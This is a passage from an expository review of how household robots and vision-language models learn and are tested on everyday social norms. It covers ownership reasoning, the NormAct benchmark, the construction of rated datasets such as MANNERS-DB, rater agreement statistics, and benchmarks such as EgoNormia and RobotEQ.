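| About 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent go first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so returning it is worthwhile once 90α exceeds 1. Very little concern for others is therefore enough to produce considerate behaviour, which is encouraging for shared objects such as mops and keys. However, the robot has to know what others will need, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how it would find out. The calculation also ignores ownership, so it implies that the robot should take a colleague's cup if the robot's user gains more from it than the colleague loses.

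Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) represent ownership explicitly in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*. They point out that a robot collecting rubbish should throw away an empty drinks can but not an unopened one. Their system stores the probability that each object belongs to each person, along with rules such as not throwing away anything that somebody owns. If it assigns a 75% probability to someone owning a wallet, it leaves the wallet alone as long as its user has set the threshold for obeying rules below 75%.

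In simulated trials with 20 blocks, the system learned the rules and who owned what from corrections. When told to throw everything away, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. But it was easy to deceive. In a demonstration on a real robot, it refused to throw away one person's object until a second person claimed to be the object's only owner.

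Watching who uses an object can mislead a robot about who owns it, because people borrow things. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child using a parent's computer. Its system gives a language model each person's role and occupation and a log of who has used the object. It works out a set of plausible owners and asks a question only if the set is large. In a simulated home, it identified the exact owner or owners of 98.8% of objects. The researchers assumed that the robot already had the household's details, but a robot in a shared office would have to collect equivalent details.

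Asking can also reveal how people want their things handled. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes a system that watches a user's activity and asks about an object while the user is busy with it, so that the answer is easier to recall. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) instead tests whether a robot can work out such preferences from three recordings of past behaviour. Its 290 preferences include whether to fill a container halfway or completely, which for a water glass can make a small difference to how much water is wasted. A robot that knows these personal preferences still has to notice the expectations that everyone in the building shares.

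### How NormAct tests unspoken norms

Zhao and colleagues designed NormAct to test whether a model notices such expectations while it is busy with something else. Its 550 scenes come from eleven everyday tasks, with 50 variations of each, and the tasks cover five kinds of norm:

| Kind of norm | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Public rules | Crossing a road, waiting in a queue |
| Etiquette and interaction | Not interrupting, giving way, approaching before talking |
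| Resource responsibility | Turning off taps, returning shared objects, washing used dishes |
| Privacy and ownership | Keeping out of private rooms, respecting belongings |
| Social relationships | Giving priority to an elder |

In every scene, the model can reach the goal with or without breaking the norm, and the researchers checked that at least one plan satisfies both. The model receives a first-person picture and a copy with the objects numbered, then plans with high-level actions such as taking an object or washing hands. The simulator carries out the plan and returns a new picture, for up to three rounds, and the model decides when it has finished. One evaluator then scores whether the goal was reached, and another scores whether the norm was followed. A plan that breaks the norm at any step fails the norm check, even if the final state complies with it.

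The same scene appears with three levels of help. With no cue, the prompt might include only the model's need to wash its hands. A *category cue* adds a broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, and a *specific cue* gives the exact rule, such as to turn off any running tap nobody is using.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in a total of 1,650 trials at each cue level. Without a cue, 779 trials reached the goal but broke the norm, and only 20.3% reached the goal and followed the norm. That share rose to 34.5% with the category cue and 50.6% with the specific one. The next table gives norm compliance alone.

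| Task | No cue | Category cue | Specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Turning off taps | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Returning shared objects | 0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Washing used dishes | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Keeping out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Respecting belongings | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100% |

Without a cue, the models never put the mop back or washed the bowl. General incompetence doesn't explain these zeros, because the models mopped the floor in 62.7% of trials and ate the bread in 64.7%. (The model plays a person in this task.) Both norms require an action after the goal is reached, and the model decides when to stop, so it probably stopped as soon as the floor was clean or the bread was gone. A running tap, by contrast, is visible from the start.

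The scoring rules also affect the results. To pass the dishes task, the model has to pick up the bowl and wash it before the trial ends. It gets no credit for a plan to wash up later, though many households would accept one. For belongings, the model passes the norm check if it takes nothing from a friend's home, even if it never asks for a drink. With the specific cue, every plan respected the friend's belongings, but only 59.3% also reached the goal.

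The tap task is the forgotten-tap case that the side-effect penalties miss, because the water is already running and nobody is using it. But it only tests whether the model turns the tap off, so a model that closed every tap it saw would pass, even though it would also turn off the water while someone was filling a bucket. Testing whether a model can tell waste from use would require matching scenes in which the tap should stay on.

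The causes of failure changed as the cues became more explicit. The model failed to recognise the norm in 47.3% of trials without a cue, but in only 12.5% with the specific cue. Over the same range, the share of trials in which it sacrificed the goal for the norm, or the norm for the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These figures are approximate, because another model assigned the causes and a human reviewer agreed with it on 97 of 120 sampled cases.

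### Why a description of the scene helped

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro, the model that reached the most goals without a cue, three other kinds of help.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A hint written by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
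| A human description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

For the tap, the description included the facts that a tap was visible and water was running, but no instruction to act. This worked nearly as well as stating the rule. Retrieving norms from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 situational norms, hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble picking out the relevant evidence in a scene than knowing the norms. A model given a general norm about saving water, for instance, may still not notice that a tap is running.

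The comparison favours the descriptions, however. People who knew the norm wrote them, and their choice of facts can hint at it. The description for private rooms even told the model to consider whether it should enter. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene, so poor retrieval may partly explain the poor result.

The hints in the third row came from NormPredictor, a small vision-language model that wrote them from the picture and the goal. It named the right norm in 86% of scenes with shared objects, 72% of those with taps and 44% of those with dishes. Even with these hints, Gemini 3 Pro achieved the goal and followed the norm in only 40%, 20% and 28% of them, respectively. Zhao and colleagues trained NormPredictor on 1,100 generated images that differed from the test images but covered the same eleven tasks and norms, so its results do not show that it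 could recognise a norm absent from its training data.

### Short simulated tasks and newer models

NormAct has many scenes but few norms. Its 50 mopping scenes vary the furniture and viewpoint, but the model should do the same thing in each, so they are closer to one test repeated 50 times than to 50 separate tests. Each model attempted each scene only once at each level of help. The pictures are synthetic, the numbered objects are easier to recognise than objects in a real kitchen, and a single command such as "mop the floor" replaces all the physical work. Three rounds are too few to test whether a robot remembers a tap after an hour of other chores. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and add that the norms are not culturally universal.

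Newer models have replaced the three in the test. The closest evidence about them is from *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company LUDO Robotics with 750 scored episodes of simulated household life. The models tested include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the robot can use what residents told it days earlier. Some episodes require the robot to fix a problem without being asked. In one, a child asks for a cup of wine that she has mistaken for juice. The robot has to refuse and also move the cup, because it is still within her reach.

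LUDIUS's scores cannot be compared with NormAct's because LUDIUS gives the robot the household rules in advance, which makes it more like NormAct's test with a specific cue than its test without one. Kim and colleagues still found that models tended to do worse when they had to carry out a request within safety constraints and household rules. The models were generally good at remembering what residents had said but struggled more to reason about what each resident believed.

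## Why labelled data are scarce and how they are made

Labelled data on appropriate robot behaviour are harder to collect than labelled photographs of cups, because cup photographs are plentiful and almost anyone can label one correctly. Very few recordings exist of, for example, a robot mopping beside a sleeping child, and people who watch one may disagree about whether the robot is behaving appropriately. Researchers therefore have to create most of the scenes themselves and decide how to handle the disagreement.

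To build a labelled dataset, researchers choose the contexts, obtain scenes, list the actions a robot might take, collect ratings, combine them, and split the results into training and test sets. Tjomsland and colleagues did all of this for MANNERS-DB and reported enough detail to show which steps are difficult.

### Contexts multiply

Whether a robot may vacuum depends on where and when it does so and who is nearby. For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) therefore asked people in China and the United States what a household robot should do in particular scenarios.

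Suppose a research group wants to cover 6 rooms, 4 social situations (nobody there, one busy person, one idle person, a group), 3 times of day and 2 levels of urgency. That makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 contexts. With 10 possible actions there are 1,440 combinations to judge. The group needs several scenes for each context, say 5, so that a model can't simply memorise one picture. If 15 people rate each scene, the total is

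1,440 × 5 × 15 = 108,000 ratings

At ten seconds each, this takes 300 hours. Repeating the work in five countries takes 1,500 hours, and adding one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a child is present, doubles these figures. MANNERS-DB has 88,400 ratings (11,050 sets of eight), all concerning the same living room.

Tjomsland and colleagues randomly chose the number of people, their positions, the presence of a pet and other features for each scene, instead of covering every combination. They relied on a network to learn how each feature shifts the scores. This takes much less work, but rare combinations get little coverage. Music was playing in about 10% of scenes, and about 10% had no people. If the two are independent, only about seven or eight of the 750 scenes show music playing in an empty room. The 29 recorded features also leave out the time of day and urgency, so the dataset can't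 distinguish vacuuming at midnight from vacuuming at noon.

Somebody has to label new scenes for each new place. *Mind the Context* uses OfficeDB, a companion dataset with 600 simulated scenes for each of five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room. Its network learned a home and the five offices one after another, while rehearsing on 60 stored examples. The average error on places it had already learned rose by 0.02 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.08 without rehearsal. A robot may therefore be able to discard most of its old examples.

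### Scenes that are hard to record

Researchers cannot drive a robot at someone's ankles or have it read a stranger's letters aloud to find out how people feel about it, but they can stage milder failures. In *Context Matters*, Mohamed, Lemaignan and colleagues describe a robot they stationed in a university library for a week and designed to be unhelpful. If a visitor asked about books, it replied that the books were on the shelves.

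Even this produced little usable material. The researchers discarded 58 of the 90 conversations they recorded because of face masks, missing sound, incomplete sessions or background noise, which reduced 80 minutes of recordings to 35. Recording in homes is even harder, because visitors and children may not have agreed to be filmed, and a family may not want strangers rating videos of its living room.

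With *federated learning*, each robot trains on its own recordings and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so the video stays in the home. But someone in the home then has to label the recordings, and other research groups cannot inspect them or have new raters judge them.

A robot's presence also changes how people behave. Tjomsland and colleagues cite studies in which people at first preferred a robot to stay in Hall's social zone, and felt comfortable with it in their personal zone only after some interaction. A recording from the robot's first day may therefore show reactions that disappear within a month, and a recording of people without a robot doesn't show them.

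Simulation avoids the danger and the privacy problems. Tjomsland and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes in Unity, a program for making video games, using a ready-made flat and stock characters, although they trained and tested their networks on only 750. They could place the robot between a toddler and the sofa as easily as in a corner. But the scenes are pictures seen from an outside viewpoint, and the researchers acknowledge that models trained on them may miss nuances that matter in a real room.

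Virtual reality lets participants sense a robot's size and closeness without any risk. *STARS* (2026) uses a virtual-reality dataset called SEAN Together, which pairs eight-second encounters with participants' ratings of the robot. These encounters are too short to capture annoyance that builds up over time, such as from being followed around the house.

According to *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (2025), asking people on the spot about a real robot is one of the methods researchers support most strongly, but it is often too expensive. For the grid above, ten-minute encounters with 15 people for each of the 1,440 combinations would take 3,600 hours, even with only one scene per context.

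### What the raters saw

Each MANNERS-DB scene has either a circle around the robot, showing the area in which it would act, or an arrow showing the direction. Raters scored eight actions per scene from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). Seven were the same in both kinds of scene: vacuuming, mopping, and carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects or large objects. The eighth was picking things up in circle scenes and starting a conversation in arrow scenes. Counting the two kinds of scene separately gives 16 actions.

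Waiting was not on the list, so a score of 4 for vacuuming means that people would find it fitting, but they might still prefer the robot to wait.

The researchers recruited English speakers through a crowdsourcing site and collected about 15 sets of ratings per scene. To catch careless raters, they asked whether the picture contained a child or an animal. They also asked raters to explain their scores, and one wrote, "Noise is not a problem, since the room is empty."

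Most results were unsurprising. Raters preferred the robot to stay farther from people when it vacuumed, mopped or carried furniture, but distance mattered less when it carried drinks. They liked conversation best when the robot and the nearest person faced each other.

However, the raters also scored starting a conversation as most appropriate inside the intimate zone, and scores fell steadily as the distance grew. Based on earlier research, Tjomsland and colleagues had expected low scores there and a peak in the personal zone. The results differed possibly because the raters were looking at a picture, and people with a robot 40 cm from their face might have answered differently.

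### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each judge 100 clips:

| | B: appropriate | B: inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **A: appropriate** | 82 | 8 |
| **A: inappropriate** | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84% of clips. But each calls 90% of the clips appropriate, so if they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

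κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

They agree on only 2 of the 18 clips that at least one of them found inappropriate, and those are the clips a robot most needs to learn from.

Published figures are better than this. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025), which labels a robot's social errors and successes in conversation, reports 91.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76. Together these imply about 63% agreement by chance alone. For the library robot, kappa was 0.70.

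Such figures depend on who the raters are. Three undergraduates, trained with shared definitions and guidelines, labelled SHREC. A little over ten students and graduates labelled *RobotEQ*, taking the robot's point of view. Training makes raters more consistent, but agreement among a few students does not show that care home residents would agree with them.

Tjomsland and colleagues used the *intraclass correlation* for scores from 1 to 5. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between scenes rather than between people rating the same scene.

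| Action | One rater | Average of all raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping (circle) | 0.339 | 0.860 |
| Vacuuming (circle) | 0.317 | 0.848 |
| Picking things up (circle) | 0.192 | 0.740 |
| Starting a conversation (arrow) | 0.111 | 0.600 |
| Carrying drinks (circle) | 0.048 | 0.378 |

Averages are more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. If *r* is the value for one rater, the value for an average of *k* raters is

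kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The published averages fit this formula with 12 raters per scene instead of the reported 15. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires averaging about 9 raters for vacuuming and about 80 for carrying drinks. MannersDB+, a later version of the dataset with 3,000 scenes and three kinds of robot, has only about three raters per scene. If its raters agree with each other as much as the original raters did, the reliability of its averages is about 0.58 for vacuuming and 0.13 for carrying drinks.

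Tjomsland and colleagues conclude that agreement was high, which is true of the averages for vacuuming and mopping but not of individual raters. Agreement on carrying drinks may be low because people disagree about when a robot should do it, or because they find it about equally acceptable everywhere, which leaves little difference between scenes to agree on. The second case would be harmless, because a robot does not need to rank scenes that are all fine.

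### What a majority vote discards

Suppose 15 people judge whether a robot may vacuum while someone reads on the sofa. Eight say yes and seven say no, so a majority vote labels the action "appropriate". Vacuuming an empty room gets the same label by 15 votes to 0. A robot trained on these labels would learn to treat the two cases alike, although nearly half the raters objected to vacuuming near the reader.

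A close vote also depends heavily on who is on the panel. If 45% of the population would accept the vacuuming, a random panel of 15 will still vote in favour about 35% of the time, and a panel of three about 43% of the time.

An average preserves more information but can still hide a split. Seven scores of 1, seven of 5 and one of 3 average 3.0, the same as fifteen scores of 3. The standard deviation, which measures spread, is 1.9 for the first set and 0 for the second. Publishing it with the average takes almost no extra work, and publishing every individual score is better.

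Rules for settling disagreements between labellers can also favour one side. Two people labelled the library recordings, and when only one of them saw a failure, Mohamed and colleagues recorded no failure, which favours the robot. In a dataset about injuries, designers would probably want the opposite rule.

### Removing unusual raters

Careless raters are worth removing because they shrink the difference between the average scores of good and bad actions. Suppose 3 of 15 people click at random, so that their scores average 3. If everyone else gives one scene a 5 for an excellent action and another a 1 for a terrible one, the averages become 4.6 and 1.4, and the difference falls from 4 points to 3.2. Tjomsland and colleagues mention an earlier project that kept the 10 most consistent of 15 judgements, but they did not consider this necessary for their own data.

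But suppose the three people use wheelchairs, and the robot is carrying a table through the only doorway. They rate the robot's behaviour 1 and the other twelve rate it 4, so the average is 3.4. A filter that removes people who disagree with the majority would raise the average to 4.0 by deleting the best-informed ratings. The filter for SocNavData2026 carried the same risk.

Researchers can largely avoid this by testing attention separately from opinion. They can ask a question with a correct answer, such as whether there is a dog in the picture, and repeat a question to see whether raters answer it consistently. Neither test penalises raters for unusual but sincere views. Raters who pass should stay in the dataset, however much they disagree with the others.

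There is also evidence that disagreement contains useful information. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS* (a different system from *STARS*), borrowed a method that streaming services use to recommend films. The system learns a list of numbers for each rater, each scene and each action. In its basic form, it predicts a score as

score = Σ_k p_k q_k r_k + b_rater + b_scene + b

Here *p*, *q* and *r* are the lists for the rater, the scene and the action. The term *b_rater* is higher for raters who tend to give high scores, *b_scene* is higher for scenes that tend to receive them, and *b* is a general starting level. The full system also uses a description of the scene.

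In MannersDB+, 444 people rated about 21 scenes each. Adding information about the rater reduced the best network's typical error from 1.26 to 1.09 points and raised the correlation between its predictions and the actual scores from 0.31 to 0.57. At least some of the disagreement between raters therefore depended on who was rating and was not just noise.

Part of the gain may come from the generosity term, which raises or lowers all of a person's scores equally and so doesn't change which action a robot should choose. The system also needs earlier ratings from the person concerned, which a visitor won't have given. For visitors, a robot could use the spread of opinion in the dataset to avoid actions that a sizeable minority strongly objects to.

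### Splitting the data and training a network

Researchers can separate training from test data in different ways.

| Kept out of training | What the test measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scenes | Judging an unfamiliar scene | MANNERS-DB |
| Whole participants | Predicting the views of an unfamiliar person | SEAN Together, as used in *STARS* |
| Individual ratings | Predicting a familiar person's view of another scene | Ozbey and colleagues |

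A robot in a family home mainly needs to handle new scenes with familiar people. A robot in a railway station also has to deal with strangers, so a good result with familiar raters is weaker evidence of how well it would work there.

Tjomsland and colleagues used 650 scenes for training and tuning and kept 100 for testing. Their plain network passes the 29 features through one layer of 800 units and produces a score and an uncertainty for each of the 16 actions. They compared it with a *Bayesian neural network*, which stores a range of plausible values for each connection instead of just one. Running it repeatedly with different values from those ranges shows how much its answers vary.

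They measured the *root-mean-square error*, a typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes:

| How the networks learned | Plain network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 actions together | 0.463 | 0.480 |
| Actions in a circle, then along an arrow | 0.600 | 0.530 |
| One action after another | 0.968 | 0.630 |

A household robot will probably have to learn new actions after it is delivered, and networks tend to forget what they learned earlier when they learn something new. The Bayesian network forgot less because it made smaller changes to the connections with the least uncertainty. The errors in the last row are partly due to the networks having only an eighth as many examples per action.

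The Bayesian network also separated two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of similar examples, and *aleatoric* uncertainty from ambiguity in the data, such as disagreement between raters. Among the example scenes, epistemic uncertainty was higher for rarer kinds, such as a room with no people. By the researchers' measures, the network's confident predictions were accurate 80% of the time, compared with 31% for a common alternative method. When its predictions were inaccurate, it signalled uncertainty 89% of the time, compared with 5% for the alternative. A robot could use this signal to decide when to ask somebody.

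The results for disagreement are much weaker. The network did not detect any disagreement in the original labels, which Tjomsland and colleagues attribute to high agreement among raters. To test the network, they replaced the scores for seven actions with 1 in half the data and 5 in the other half, and the uncertainty in their example rose for those actions. This shows that the network can detect an extreme artificial split, but not that it can detect the ordinary disagreement that the low single-rater values suggest.

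Errors from different studies are also hard to compare. The 0.46 above is probably measured against averages of about 15 ratings. *Mind the Context* reports 0.78 against averages of about three, and *GRACE* reports 1.21 for a similar plain network against individual ratings. If a model predicted the population's average opinion perfectly, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 around it, the model's error would be 1.2/√15 ≈ 0.31 against averages of 15 ratings, 1.2/√3 ≈ 0.69 against averages of three and 1.2 against individual ratings. Much of the difference between the published errors could therefore come from the number of raters rather than the quality of the models.

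### Asking raters for their reasons

Two people may give vacuuming the same low score, one because of the noise and the other because a child is close to the robot. The score alone does not tell a robot whether a quieter motor would help. *GRACE* describes a system that uses the reasons raters wrote for MannersDB+:

1. It sorts scenes into "certain" ones, where raters gave similar scores, and "uncertain" ones, where they did not. A classifier learns to predict the type from the scene's features.
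2. For a certain scene, a language model reads a description and supplies the scores.
3. For an uncertain scene, another network corrects the language model's scores using a person's explanation.

To turn the explanations into numbers, one of the researchers read 100 of them and found nine recurring topics, such as safety, crowding and whether people were busy. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the rest by topic, and its labels matched hers in 95% of checks on another 200 explanations. Two of the nine topics appeared too rarely to use.

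GPT-4o's scores alone had an error of 1.37, and the full system reduced this to 1.10. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the researchers also trained a correction network without them. On ratings with a usable explanation, this network's error was 1.21, compared with 1.09 for the network that had the explanations.

However, each explanation was written by the person who gave the score the network was meant to predict, and was written to justify that score. An explanation such as "There is a child next to the robot" strongly suggests a low score for carrying furniture. A real robot would need the reason before anyone had judged its action, so the improvement is probably smaller in practice.

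The system is also poor at recognising when it needs an explanation. Its best classifiers scored 0.64 on MANNERS-DB and 0.56 on MannersDB+, where guessing would score 0.50. People asked to predict whether others would agree scored only 0.50 and 0.45. *GRACE* suggests that more raters per scene would help, because three scores are too few to show how much opinions vary.

### From a published dataset to an established one

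Roesler's *Survey on Robot Behavior Adaptation to Human Social Norms* (2021) invited researchers to say how following norms affects people's view of robots and what a good benchmark for such behaviour should include. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2023) describes the survey and explains that it asked about robots in general because earlier experiments had each tested only particular scenarios. Those experiments had found that people viewed norm-following robots more favourably.

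An accompanying session discussed whether robots should follow human norms or have their own, and whether norms can be programmed or must be learned through interaction. If robots must learn by interacting with people, a fixed set of pictures cannot test how well they learn. But the survey gathered researchers' opinions, and the people who will live with the robots may want something else. The survey has also had little visible influence. By March 2026, the publisher's page listed only two works citing it, one of them by the editors of the same journal issue.

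*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* warns that without a standard benchmark, researchers may reach contradictory conclusions and not know which algorithms to compare theirs with. A dataset would be more likely to become a standard if it used a shared format. At present, even combining two datasets takes work. *STARS*, for example, had to convert both of its datasets into a common structure before using them.

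It would also need maintenance, with numbered versions and someone to correct mistakes. For example, *GRACE* gives 9,238 as the number of people who rated MannersDB+, whereas Ozbey and colleagues report 9,238 annotations from 444 people. The second account is consistent with three ratings for each of 3,000 scenes. The number of raters matters for judging how widely the opinions are shared.

Raters should come from many backgrounds. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, so it is feasible to collect opinions on this scale, at least with written questions about people. A robot dataset could start with a few dozen scenes in many countries before adding thousands more in a single living room.

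Finally, independent groups have to use the dataset. *GRACE*, *StARS* and *Mind the Context* all build on MANNERS-DB, but Hatice Gunes is an author of all four. Bowen Zhang and Harold Soh, who tested language models on its scenes, are an exception. SocNav1, a dataset of still navigation scenes, is widely used according to Ozbey and colleagues, but all of its 9,280 ratings come from 12 people. If it became the standard, robots would be scored against those 12 people's preferences.

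## How well vision-language models judge robot behaviour

Vision-language models have learned from so much human writing that they may be able to judge a robot's behaviour without training on appropriateness labels. To test this, researchers show a model a picture or video from the viewpoint of a person or robot in the scene, describe possible next actions, and ask which are appropriate. They then compare its answers with labels from human raters.

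A test picture might show two people talking in a corridor, with the options to drive between them, wait, or say "excuse me". No robot moves, so researchers can safely test thousands of scenes. Interpreting a score requires knowing how often guessing would be right, which is about 20% of the time with five options and 50% on a yes-or-no question.

### Choosing an action and a reason for it

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos from Ego4D, a collection of 3,650 hours of first-person video of everyday activities. The videos show people, so the models judge what a person should do next, although the researchers intend the results to be useful for robots.

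The questions cover seven categories of norm: safety, privacy, proxemics, politeness, cooperation, coordination and communication. Many of them involve a conflict between norms. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Keeping away is safer, but the partner needs help, and the correct answer is to get to dry ground first.

Each question has three parts:

1. Choose the most appropriate of five actions, one of which is "none".
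2. Choose the best of five justifications for that action.
3. Mark every action that would be sensible, even if it is not the best.

A language model created the wrong options by changing the situation and giving an action that would be right in the new one. If someone is walking a dog beside a road, for example, the right action is to keep it on a lead. Carrying the dog would be right if it were tiny and the path muddy, and letting it lead the way would be right if it were a guide dog. Because every option suits some situation, a model has to look at the video to choose between them. The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer without the video, and had two people check the rest.

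The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model chose both the right action and the right justification.

| Model | Question only | With a written description | With the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | not reported | 53.7% |
| People | not reported | not reported | 92.4% |

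Always choosing the same option would score at most 25.3%, so a model had to interpret what was happening to score higher. The human score is high partly because the researchers kept only questions on which people agreed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores no longer show what the best models can do.

Rezaei and colleagues studied the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. Zhao and colleagues concluded almost the opposite from NormAct, where models had more trouble picking out the relevant evidence than knowing the norm. This may be because EgoNormia's answer options point a model to what matters, such as the dog's lead, while nothing in NormAct's instructions pointed to the running tap.

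Rezaei and colleagues also tried *retrieval*, in which a program finds similar questions with known answers and shows them to the model before it answers. Five similar examples raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, but random examples raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from the similarity of the situations. On 11 questions about videos from robots, retrieval raised the number of correct answers from one to five, while people answered eight correctly. This is encouraging, but 11 questions are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

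### How the options affect the score

The option that EgoNormia labels correct is not always what people would want. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review the labels, and the reviewers often disagreed with them, mainly because the chosen action neglected safety or coordination. In a video of someone mowing a lawn, the labelled answer was about clearing up later and ignored the immediate danger from the mower. This is compatible with the human score of 92.4%, since someone can pick the best option offered and still think a better one is missing.

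Li and colleagues therefore had models propose actions themselves. Their annotators described 190 clips by listing the visible facts, the reasons those facts provide and the actions those reasons support. A model's score combines how well it matches the actions (*Q_A*), the facts (*Q_F*) and the links between them (*Q_S*):

R = (Q_A · Q_F · Q_S)^(1/3)

Multiplying the three scores makes it harder for two good scores to offset a bad one. A model that scores 0.8 on actions and facts but 0.2 on the links gets an *R* of 0.50, although its ordinary average is 0.60. Given the full instructions for annotators, GPT-5.4 scored 0.55. The older GPT-5.2 reached about 70% of GPT-5.4's score when its prompt set out the structure of facts, reasons and actions.

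Disagreement between annotators is another argument against questions with a single right answer. When two people independently annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which action to choose. A model that disagrees with the label may therefore have chosen an action the annotators would also find reasonable.

*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took a sample of EgoNormia's questions and replaced one wrong option in each with an action that somebody else in the video was already performing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by nearly half, because it often chose the other person's action. A robot that made this mistake in a restaurant might see a customer eating and conclude that it should eat too.

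Jung and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 1,000 questions about pictures in which copying someone else is clearly wrong. One picture shows a baseball game from the umpire's position, and the wrong options include holding the bat. GPT-5.4 answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, while one person who answered 200 of them got 94.5% right. The model scored 94.3% when the right answer was passive, such as watching, but only 50.9% when the right answer was to do something. Training five smaller models on existing first-person data made all of them worse at this test, perhaps because they had learned to rely on visible hands and feet.

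Other tests are much easier. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 92.5% of questions correctly from images and 98.75% from text. The same model chose the right action in only 45.1% of EgoNormia's videos. The easier test covered five norms, and the models did worse on *metanorms*, which are norms about how to respond to people who break other norms or fail to enforce them. A score above 90% on one test therefore does not show that a model understands norms in general.

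### Judging what a robot should do

*RobotEQ*, from May 2026, has 2,035 scenes from a robot's point of view. Only 223 are real photos, because very few of the pictures the researchers found online were suitable. An image generator produced the other 1,812. The scenes cover 56 kinds of setting, and the questions concern seven facets of behaviour: safety, privacy, proxemics, cooperation, politeness, priority and sensitivity to people's feelings.

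There are two kinds of question. In 3,171 judgement questions, the model classifies one action as proper or improper. In 3,300 spatial questions, it receives a picture with four marked areas or paths and selects all the suitable ones. At least three people labelled each action and a majority vote decided the label, so minority opinions were lost.

To take account of disagreement, the researchers also defined two measures that use the individual answers:

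- *Probability of agreement* (PA) is the share of raters who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over all questions.
- *Consensus-weighted probability of agreement* (CWPA) divides that share by the share of raters who gave the most common answer, then averages the results.

Suppose a robot could carry a tray between two people who are talking, and three raters judge whether this is proper.

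| Raters' answers | Model's answer | PA | CWPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 improper, 1 proper | Improper | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 improper, 1 proper | Proper | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 improper | Improper | 1 | 1 |
| 3 improper | Proper | 0 | 0 |

A model that agrees with the majority of raters always gets a CWPA of 1, but its PA can reach 1 only if the raters are unanimous. Under both measures, disagreeing with the majority lowers a model's score less when raters are divided than when they are unanimous. GPT-5.5 had the highest average CWPA of any model, 72.9%, compared with 85.2% for people.

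The main measure is *Macro-F1*. For each of the two answers, "proper" and "improper", the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where *TP* is the number of times the model gave that answer correctly, *FP* the number of times it gave it wrongly, and *FN* the number of times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. It matters here because 63.2% of the actions are proper. A model that approved of everything would be right 63.2% of the time, but its Macro-F1 would be only 38.7%. Random answers would score about 49%.

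| | Generated scenes | Real scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% | 74.3% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9% | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 71.2% | 69.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 68.4% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 66.2% | 66.9% |
| People | 92.4% | 86.9% | 89.6% |

GPT-5.5 disagreed with the majority label on about a quarter of the actions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about two points lower than Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about two points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance may explain these differences, because they are small and the average gives the 223 real scenes as much weight as the 1,812 generated ones. But they suggest that general progress in AI need not bring much progress on this test. A small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, was less than four points behind the leader.

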